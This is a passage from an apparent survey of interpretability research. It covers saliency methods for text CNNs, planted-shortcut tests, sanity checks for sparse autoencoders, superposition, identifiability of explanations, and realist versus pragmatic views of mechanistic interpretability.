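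They also expose a flaw in it. Like filter A in the first example, a word can raise the totals of both classes and have no influence on the verdict, yet still get credit for raising the predicted class. With two classes, whose totals are $z_1$ and $z_2$, the gradient of the probability $p_1$ avoids this:

$$\frac{\partial p_1}{\partial x} = p_1(1-p_1)\,\frac{\partial (z_1 - z_2)}{\partial x}$$

The ranking of the words here depends only on the difference between the totals, not on the factor in front. This raised the hit rate from 86% to 95% on Yelp but lowered it from 89% to 81% on the newsgroups, so it isn't a general remedy.

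Deleting single words did worse on Yelp than picking words at random. This method also measured the change in one class's total, so the same flaw may partly explain this. Max-pooling probably contributes too, because a filter's next-best phrase can replace the deleted one. Deleting seven words at a time raised the hit rate to 70%.

Poerner and colleagues acknowledge that a word's origin is an imperfect guide to its relevance, since a favourable review can contain complaints and will almost certainly contain neutral sentences. They therefore trust the comparisons between methods more than the absolute figures. A high score shows that a method finds words suited to the class, but not that it finds the words this network used. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's class-guessing task has the same weakness.

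Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, made sure that the network used the planted evidence. They added artificial words to the vocabulary, inserted them into copies of real texts and let them determine the label. These altered copies made the training set 20% larger. There were three kinds of shortcut:

- a single word that gives away the class
- a word that gives away the class only if a second word is also present
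- two words whose order determines the class

They then compared two networks on new texts that all contained the shortcut. The network trained with the shortcut was right at least 99.7% of the time, and one trained only on the original texts was right 50% of the time. The second result shows that the rest of the text gave no help, so the shortcut words must have decided the first network's answers.

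The next table gives the share of shortcut words that each method ranked at the top for film reviews. Bastings and colleagues tested BERT and an LSTM, but no text CNN.

| Method and network | Single word | Word with context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Length of the gradient, BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient × input, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
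| Gradient × input, BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LIME, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| LIME, BERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

A method can find every single-word shortcut in a network but miss much of a two-word shortcut in the same network. It can also work on one network and fail on another. Bastings and colleagues recommend using the length of the gradient to find such shortcuts in BERT, although other researchers had dismissed it as too simple. The results come from one training run per network, but differences as large as that between 0.99 and 0.59 are unlikely to be noise.

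The recommendation seems to conflict with Zafar and colleagues' finding that gradient explanations of BERT hardly changed when they randomised the layers on top. Both results could be true if the gradient is large for unusual words, such as the artificial ones, regardless of how the classifier uses them. Running the method on the network that never saw the shortcut would test this. If it ranked the artificial words at the top there too, its high score on BERT would be weak evidence that it can detect the shortcut.

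The accuracy check would also be essential for a text CNN. A one-layer network can't learn the ordered pair when the two words are further apart than its window, because max-pooling discards the order of n-grams. It would do little better than guessing on the shortcut texts, and an explanation that didn't highlight the planted words might still be faithful.

### Planted features and sparse autoencoders

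For sparse autoencoders, the answer to plant is a set of directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 random directions $\mathbf{f}_i$, the true features:

$$\mathbf{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, \mathbf{f}_i$$

Here $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 otherwise, and $c_i$ is its strength. On average, 20 features were active at once. The autoencoders had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active latents, so their settings matched the data, which nobody can arrange for a real network.

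Korznikov and colleagues measured two things. Explained variance is 1 if the autoencoder reconstructs the activations perfectly and 0 if it does no better than always giving the average. Recovery is the cosine similarity between a true feature and the nearest latent's direction $\mathbf{d}_j$:

$$\text{recovery}(\mathbf{f}_i) = \max_j \frac{\langle \mathbf{f}_i, \mathbf{d}_j \rangle}{\|\mathbf{f}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{d}_j\|}$$

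In the easier of two settings, each feature was active on one input in 160. Three common types of autoencoder (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. A fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

Wrong directions can still reconstruct an activation well because different sets of directions can produce the same sum. If the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the activation (3, 1) is three times the first plus the second. It is also twice (1, 0) plus (1, 1), which also uses two directions, but (1, 1) is not a true feature. With 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, there are far more alternatives.

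Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its stricter rule. TopK keeps a fixed number of latents for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch and JumpReLU uses adjustable thresholds. The looser rules leave training more room to settle on a different set of directions. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it separately. A match between TopK's rule and the data doesn't explain its success, because the number of active features varies around 20 with a standard deviation of about 4.5 and is exactly 20 for only about 9% of inputs.

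In the harder setting, the frequencies varied as widely as they seem to in real networks, from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000. All four types now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. Rare features contribute little to the reconstruction error, so training does little to recover them.

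These percentages count every feature equally, but some features are active far more often than others. With this spread of frequencies, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 59% of all the times a feature is active, and the most common 43% account for about 99%. If the autoencoders recovered exactly the most common features, the three weaker types captured over half of the features active in a typical input and TopK captured nearly all of them, but all four types missed the rarer features.

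The artificial features were active independently of one another, unlike real features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provide artificial data whose features are correlated and arranged in hierarchies. They describe it as a lower bound, since an autoencoder that fails when activations really are sums of feature directions is unlikely to work on a language model. When Korznikov and colleagues ran the four types of autoencoder on this data with 20 active latents, the average best cosine similarity was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others. With 100 active latents, it was 0.83 for TopK and at most 0.50 for the others.

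### Autoencoders with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an autoencoder can score when part of it has learned nothing. An autoencoder's encoder decides when each latent is active and how strongly, and its decoder holds each latent's direction. They trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, and compared them with three restricted versions. The first kept the decoder at its random starting values, the second kept the encoder at its random starting values, and the third let the decoder's directions change only while their cosine similarity to the starting values stayed at 0.8 or above.

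These baselines scored about as well as fully trained autoencoders on three tests. The first measures how accurately a language model predicts from a latent's label whether a text activates that latent, and the baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90. Probing measures how well the single best latent identifies a concept such as a profession or a programming language. The baselines scored 0.69 against 0.72, where guessing gives 0.5. Editing replaces some latents' values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", for example, and checks whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The baselines scored 0.73 against 0.72.

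No single baseline achieved all of these scores, as the figures for the BatchTopK autoencoders show:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The 0.69 for probing comes from the version with a fixed decoder, and the 0.73 for editing comes from the version with a nearly fixed one. The fixed decoder's editing score of 0.55 is only slightly better than the score of about 0.5 that an edit that did nothing would get, because the score averages the success of the intended change and the preservation of everything else. In a later layer of Gemma and in Llama-3-8B, every version scored between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones, so we can learn very little from those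 results about what training contributes.

The nearly fixed decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be a latent's starting direction and $\mathbf{u}$ any direction at right angles to it. The rule allows

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

In 2,304 dimensions, a random starting direction is almost perpendicular to any particular feature, so training can point $\mathbf{u}$ at the feature and reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6. Two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that these latents have practically no chance of coinciding with a given feature, but a latent can still point largely towards it.

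It also matters which part is random. A label describes when a latent is active, and probing uses the same activations, so both depend directly on the encoder. The two versions with a restricted decoder still had a fully trained encoder, so their good results on these measures are less surprising. The version with a random encoder is the closest equivalent of random filters over trained word vectors. Only about 30% of its latents had label scores above 0.7, whereas the version with a nearly fixed decoder had an average score of 0.88. The random-encoder version's probing score was 0.14 above guessing, compared with 0.22 for the fully trained autoencoder.

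With three training runs of each version, the fully trained autoencoders were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing, and they explained more variance in all 30. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines match them, but the baselines come much closer than people would expect from autoencoders with random parts. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that when a dictionary has tens of thousands of latents, some will fit almost any concept by chance. They present the work as a criticism of the usual measures rather than a verdict against autoencoders. The results support that criticism well, since latents can evidently get good labels even when the decoder hasn't learned the model's own directions.

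No direct rebuttal seems to have appeared, but related studies show that the result depends on the measure. *SAE-Audit* (2026) applies autoencoders to descriptions of clinical trials. For each labelled attribute of a trial, it selects the best latent on half of the trials and computes its F1 on the other half, to avoid rewarding lucky choices. The average F1 was 0.40 for trained latents, 0.22 for random directions and 0.14 for neurons. But when probes predicted whether a trial would be completed, trained latents outperformed random directions by only 1.8 percentage points (interval −1.2 to 4.9). Trained latents matched human categories better, but random directions contained nearly as much of the information needed for the prediction.

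Researchers have also looked for tests that random dictionaries can't pass. For example, *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares autoencoders trained from different random starts. When training was short, reconstruction could seem to have converged even though the autoencoders' directions were barely more alike than random ones. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), latents from a randomly initialised GPT-2 can also get high label scores without reappearing in another training run.

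*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses planted features to test the benchmarks themselves. It compares 35 autoencoders trained on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data with an ideal one built from the true features and with deliberately broken ones that have random weights or shuffled directions. A benchmark that doesn't rank the ideal autoencoder above the broken ones isn't measuring whether latents are right.

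### Networks written by hand

Planted data leave some doubt about how a network stores what it learned, which researchers can remove by writing the weights directly. In 2020, Yiding Hao used hand-built LSTMs to evaluate methods that attribute predictions to words. In 2023, David Lindner and colleagues released Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Arthur Conmy and colleagues used Tracr networks to check whether their software for finding circuits recovered the parts the program needs. Bastings and colleagues note that we can be certain which inputs a hand-built network uses, but that findings about such networks may not carry over to real datasets.

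A text CNN filter is simple enough to write without a compiler. To detect *not* followed directly by a word of praise, we give every word its own dimension, so that we can choose each slot score freely. *Not* scores 1 in the first slot, *good*, *great* and *pleased* score 1 in the second, and all other scores are 0. The filter's constant is −1. "Not good" then scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, while "very good" and "not bad" both score 0. After max-pooling and ReLU, the output is 1 if the text contains "not good", "not great" or "not pleased", and 0 otherwise.

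A list of top n-grams gives the right three phrases and no others. In a text with only one of these phrases, deleting either word lowers the output from 1 to 0, which correctly shows that the filter needs both. Splitting the score between the words gives each of them half, which doesn't show that both are needed, because a filter that responded to either word alone could produce the same split. Libovický's rule that every slot must contain a word from its list describes the filter exactly.

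The same rule described his wider trained filters much less well, because they add up graded scores and our filter has none. A more realistic test would give thousands of words slightly different scores in each slot, but the right answer would then be too long to state in one sentence.

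## Whether a network's features need have one human description

The hand-written filter for "not good" has an exact description because somebody chose its weights to fit one. Training adjusts weights until the network's outputs are right, and does not require each filter to have a description. Whether we can expect a trained filter to have one depends first on how far the network's behaviour determines what its filters are.

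### How far the function fixes the filters

Different sets of weights can compute the same function. If we multiply a filter's weights by a positive number $\alpha$, along with its constant if it has one, all its n-gram scores grow by that factor. ReLU and max-pooling preserve positive factors, so the pooled score grows by $\alpha$ too, and dividing the filter's class weights by $\alpha$ cancels the change:

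$$p_j' = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\max_i \langle \mathbf{u}_i, \alpha\mathbf{f}_j\rangle\right) = \alpha\, p_j \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{W_{kj}}{\alpha}\, p_j' = W_{kj}\, p_j$$

This rescaling leaves the class totals unchanged on every text. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that it fails with a function such as tanh, because scaling tanh's input does not scale its output by the same factor.

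The size of a score therefore can't be interpreted on its own. "Poorly designed junk" scores 7.31 on one Elec filter and "still working perfect" scores 6.42 on another, but we could double the second filter's scores and halve its class weights without changing any of the network's classifications. The gap between a filter's class weights has the same problem, so to compare two filters by that gap, we have to multiply each filter's gap by its typical pooled score.

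We can also reorder the filters, or add the same amount to a filter's weight for every class, since softmax depends only on the differences between class totals. None of these changes affects the ranking of a filter's n-grams or the class for which it has the largest weight, so a label based on these stays the same.

Mixing filters is different. Suppose for a moment that the network had no pooling and no ReLU, and that $\mathbf{s}$ holds the scores of all its filters for one n-gram. We could replace the filters with mixtures of them, using any invertible matrix $M$, and let the last layer undo the mixing:

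$$(WM^{-1})(M\mathbf{s}) = W\mathbf{s}$$

Every filter would have changed and the function would not. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, make this argument about word vectors, and it applies to the word vectors of a text CNN. Here $\mathbf{g}$ is a filter's weights for one slot:

$$\langle M\mathbf{w},\, (M^{-1})^{T}\mathbf{g}\rangle = \langle \mathbf{w}, \mathbf{g}\rangle$$

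There is no point in asking what the seventeenth number of a word vector stands for, because we can scramble the coordinates of all the vectors in the same way, adjust the filters to match, and keep every slot score unchanged.

Pooling rules this out for the filters themselves. In the next example, we replace filters G and H with the mixtures G + H and G − H, pool the new scores, and then try to recover the old ones by halving their sum and difference.

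| Text | G | H | G + H | G − H | G rebuilt | H rebuilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: one n-gram, scoring 4 on G and 4 on H | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2: two n-grams, scoring (4, 0) and (0, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3: one n-gram, scoring (4, 0) | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The mixtures give texts 2 and 3 the same pooled scores, although H told them apart. No choice of class weights can repair that. The reason is that the highest sum can be lower than the sum of the highest scores:

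$$\max_i\,(s_{iG} + s_{iH}) \;\le\; \max_i s_{iG} + \max_i s_{iH}$$

The two sides are equal only if the same n-gram scores highest on both filters. ReLU has a similar effect, since ReLU(3 − 2) is 1 but ReLU(3) + ReLU(−2) is 3.

Elhage and colleagues say that a layer has a privileged basis when some step, such as an activation function, acts on each of its units separately. They think the question of whether a single neuron is interpretable makes sense only in such a layer. Text CNN filters meet this condition, so reading them individually is less arbitrary than reading the coordinates of a word vector, but a feature still may not line up with a filter.

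According to *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), Petzka and colleagues proved in 2020 that reordering and positive scaling are the only symmetries of ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no pooling. The exception is networks in which two neurons switch on at exactly the same boundary, as the copies of filter C did in the ablation example. No general description of the symmetries is known for networks with more than one hidden layer, according to *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026).

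These results assume that the network's output is known for every possible input. A training set specifies labels only for its own texts, so two training runs can reach equal accuracy with different functions and different filters. The task therefore does not necessarily determine which filters a network learns.

### Why one filter may hold several features

Elhage and colleagues showed how features can share units. They trained a small network to compress five features of differing importance into two numbers and then recover them with the help of a ReLU. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Features that are rarely present seldom occur together,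 so interference between them adds little error.

A text CNN's pooled scores cannot be negative, which rules out the opposite pairs, but its features can still overlap. Suppose a network sorts texts into three topics using two filters, whose pooled scores are $p_1$ and $p_2$. The topic totals are $p_1 - p_2$ for sport, $p_2 - p_1$ for politics and $p_1 + p_2 - 1$ for music.

| The text contains | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Sport | Politics | Music |
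|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a sport phrase | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| a politics phrase | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| a music phrase | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a sport phrase and a politics phrase | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network classifies the first three rows correctly. Filter 1 responds to both sport and music, so neither topic's name fits it, and no filter responds only to music. The network misclassifies a text about sport and politics as music, but if such texts are rare, this arrangement is still better than dropping a topic.

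How many features can share a layer depends on how the next layer reads them. According to the theory surveyed in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single linear map can recover every combination of active features only if the layer's width grows nearly with the square of the number active at once. A decoder that searches for the sparsest explanation needs a width that grows only in proportion to that number. The last layer of a text CNN is a linear map and a long review contains many phrases, so fewer features can share the layer before it than the geometry alone suggests. But the last layer only has to predict the right class, which is far easier than recovering every phrase.

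Shi and colleagues also describe a trained network whose neurons are each shared by several functions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, one per input. Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 functions. When they moved one function's pattern of activity onto the neurons of another, the strongest output moved to the second function in every pair they tested. The mechanism is therefore clear, although a name for any single neuron would be wrong. This arrangement appeared only when training penalized large errors more heavily than the usual squared error does. With squared error, the network computed only half of the functions.

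Shortage of units is not the only cause of sharing. Lecomte and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, show that a neuron can pick up unrelated features even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. At the start of training, each feature happens to match one neuron slightly better than the rest, and training strengthens that match. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, two given features start at the same neuron with probability $1/m$, so the expected number of such pairs is

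$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{m}$$

With 50 features and 50 neurons, 24.5 pairs of features are expected to share a neuron before training, and with 500 neurons the number is still about 2.5. In the toy model, roughly half of these pairs still share a neuron after training, because their weights have opposite signs and ReLU removes the interference. Each input in the toy model contains only one feature, so sharing a neuron does unusually little harm to the model's performance.

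The Yelp filter that responds to both "was super intriguing" and "go wrong" may do so by accident. Both phrase families indicate a positive review, so the last layer can use a single score for them, and training does not push the filter to separate them. The cause may also be a shortage of filters, since reviewers praise things in far more ways than 10 or 50 filters can keep apart. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) found more single-meaning neurons in models with more neurons, but a wider layer would reduce sharing under either explanation. Sharing caused by a shortage should more or less disappear once filters outnumber phrase families, whereas accidental sharing should decline gradually, in proportion to $1/m$ for $m$ filters. Nobody seems to have tested this on a text CNN.

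A mixed list of top phrases is therefore poor evidence of superposition. Barez and colleagues make the same point about neurons in general. For superposition, Shi and colleagues also require that the features' directions overlap and that a decoder can recover each feature. Rotating a layer's axes can make every neuron respond to several features even when the features' directions are all at right angles to one another.

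A filter sometimes responds to fewer concepts than it seems to. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) objects that earlier studies of polysemantic neurons did not check whether the inputs shared a word. In a text CNN with one vector per word, *bank* has the same slot score in "river bank" and "bank loan", so someone who reads the filter's top phrases sees two concepts when the filter is responding to one word.

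### When several explanations fit the same evidence

Even if a filter did only one thing, the evidence might not tell us which. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives this a formal definition. An interpretability task consists of a set of questions about the network, a set of admissible explanations, and a measure of error. If $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the network's true answer to question $q$, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ predicts, and $D$ measures the difference, the error of $e$ is its average over the questions:

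$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

Here $\mu$ is how often each question comes up. The task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error. Identifiability depends as much on the questions and the admissible explanations as on the network. If several explanations tie for the lowest error, the paper recommends reporting all of them.

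One of the two sources of ties is underspecification, which means that many explanations predict the same observations, as "praise" and "emphatic opinion" did for filter A on fan letters. It mainly affects methods that record activations without changing them, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. The paper's remedy is to admit fewer explanations, for example by favouring simple ones. For a text CNN filter, we can often do better by finding a phrase on which two labels predict different responses and computing the filter's response from its table of slot scores.

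An overdetermined network contains several mechanisms, each sufficient to produce the behaviour, so tests that remove parts can give misleading answers. In the paper's example, an input X is 0 or 1, two nodes A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Keeping only A and setting B to 0 gives the right output every time, and so does keeping only B and setting A to 0. Preferring the smaller explanation doesn't help, since each has one node and swapping them leaves the network unchanged. Setting a node to 1 when X is 0 does help. If we set A to 1, the output is 1, but it would be 0 if only B mattered. Setting B to 1 rules out "only A matters" in the same way, which leaves only the explanation that includes both nodes.

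In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit equally well in networks small enough to search completely. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They explained this network in two ways.

First they looked for circuits, parts of the network that still give the right answers when the rest is removed, and found 85. For each circuit they listed every consistent way to read its neurons as logic gates such as AND and OR. They found 535.8 readings per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. Then they worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that respond to interventions exactly as the steps of one of the algorithms would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each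 algorithm.

The number grew quickly with network size. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

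The circuit counts probably overstate the disagreement. Two circuits that differ by one unimportant connection count as two explanations, though most people would call them the same. XOR also has only four input combinations, so a first-layer neuron has at most four typical activations and three places to draw a line between "0" and "1". Three neurons therefore allow up to 27 readings, even without the second layer. A task with more inputs would leave less freedom in how to read the neurons. The two algorithms are a more serious disagreement, because they describe different computations and both passed a strict intervention test.

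A one-layer text CNN leaves much less to disagree about, because the location and order of its computation are known. Copies of a filter can still be equally good candidates, as can short labels that leave out different parts of the same table. In deeper networks, the problem also extends to finding the features. Shi and colleagues conclude that reconstructing activations accurately cannot by itself identify the directions behind them, and Heap and colleagues found that labels can score well even when the transformer is random.

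### Whether good features must be human ones

A filter might have exactly one description and still match no human concept. The main argument that it should match one is the researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. A litre of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but almost everything the gas does to distant objects depends on a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Wentworth argues that most systems can be summed up this way for anyone who deals with them from a distance. Different learners, including people, should therefore arrive at much the same summaries if they have to predict the same world.

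Some evidence suggests that networks converge on similar features. Elhage and colleagues note that vision models reliably develop curve detectors. In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues compared separately trained image networks and found that some features recurred and others did not. Groups of units often covered the same subspace in different networks while the individual units differed, which weakens the case for naming single units. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues compared models by which items each one places close together. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the agreement reached only about 0.16 out of a maximum of 1.

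Agreement among networks doesn't show that they agree with people, because networks often share training data and architectures and so may share tendencies that people lack. The argument is also weaker for a classifier than for a system that has to predict many things. A network that only separates good reviews from bad ones can rely on phrases like "my 3 year old", which predict the label in clothing reviews but summarise nothing about the world. Text does favour human concepts in one way, since people used those concepts to write it. This may partly explain why Libovický's single-word filters agreed so well with a lexicon of opinion words.

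The best-known evidence against convergence is *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Andrew Ilyas, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues (2019). They altered pictures of ten kinds of object very slightly so that a trained network misclassified them, then labelled each picture with the wrong class the network had chosen. To a person, every picture looked mislabelled, such as a dog labelled as a cat. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified 63% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

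In a stricter version, every class always received the label of the next class in the list. Anything visible in the pictures then pointed to the wrong answer, so a network that relied on it should have done worse than guessing. The new network was still right 44% of the time, so it must have learned patterns that people can't see and that predict the class in ordinary pictures. Preetum Nakkiran replied that one can also construct adversarial examples without any such useful patterns, so the finding doesn't explain all of them. But the examples that do contain these patterns are enough to show that a feature can be predictive, learnable and invisible to people.

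A text CNN can use a pattern that is too spread out for people to notice, even though they can read every word. A filter could rank thousands of neutral words by slight differences in how often they occur in good reviews, and each difference would look like noise. Words such as *heather* and *pasolini* on Libovický's lists may come from a pattern like this, or they may be accidents of a small training set.

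Timo Freiesleben's *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) is a philosophical analysis of the view that networks must form human concepts to do difficult tasks and that they store these concepts in single units. He concludes that networks may learn both human and non-human concepts, and that the evidence is against individual units storing human concepts. It is useful to separate the two questions, as he does, because a network could represent praise even if no single filter detects it.

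A third possibility is that people lack a concept now but could learn it. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues searched for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They looked for directions in its activations that represented chess concepts, and kept a direction only if example positions could teach the concept to another network and the concept went beyond what human games contained. Four grandmasters solved puzzles built on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then all did better on new puzzles of the same kind.

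The study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. It also kept only teachable concepts, so it doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. It does show that a network's concept with no human match can later gain one. Elhage and colleagues allow for the same possibility when they decline to define features as properties that people understand. They suggest that a protein-folding network might discover an important chemical structure that nobody initially recognises.

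### The true mechanism or a useful description

How people judge rival explanations and unfamiliar features depends on what they think an explanation is for. Realists hold that a network implements a particular mechanism and that research should find it. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that networks contain implicit explanations which people can extract and understand. In his December 2025 essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao, the first author of the study of weight-sparse transformers, defended the goal of understanding networks fully.

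Gao was partly answering Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind. That same month, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they described moving away from complete reverse-engineering and towards specific safety problems, measuring their progress on tasks that stand in for those problems. On the pragmatic view, an explanation is good if it lets people predict and control the network, and a network can have several good explanations. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe physical systems in different terms but make identical predictions.

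*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also takes the pragmatic side, but its argument is compatible with realism. Identifiability matters to realists too, because finding the true algorithm requires evidence that distinguishes it from other candidates. Realists can reply that when two explanations fit the evidence equally well, it may only be because nobody has yet run the right test, as with nodes A and B, where one extra intervention was enough to decide between them.

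Ties between explanations matter to pragmatists too, because two explanations that agree on every test so far may disagree about the next input, and then they are not equally useful. The paper warns engineers that a benchmark of usefulness still needs a comparison with random networks and an estimate of uncertainty. How much these problems matter depends on how the explanation is used. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature from its presence in the activations up to an explanation of the network's computation. A monitor that only has to detect when a topic comes up can work with a claim near the bottom of that scale.

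The weights and four lines of arithmetic are the mechanism of a one-layer text CNN, which answers the realist's main question. We still have to choose a short description, and the pragmatic view seems right about that choice. For example, whether the Yelp filter's label has to mention "go wrong" depends on which texts the label must cover.
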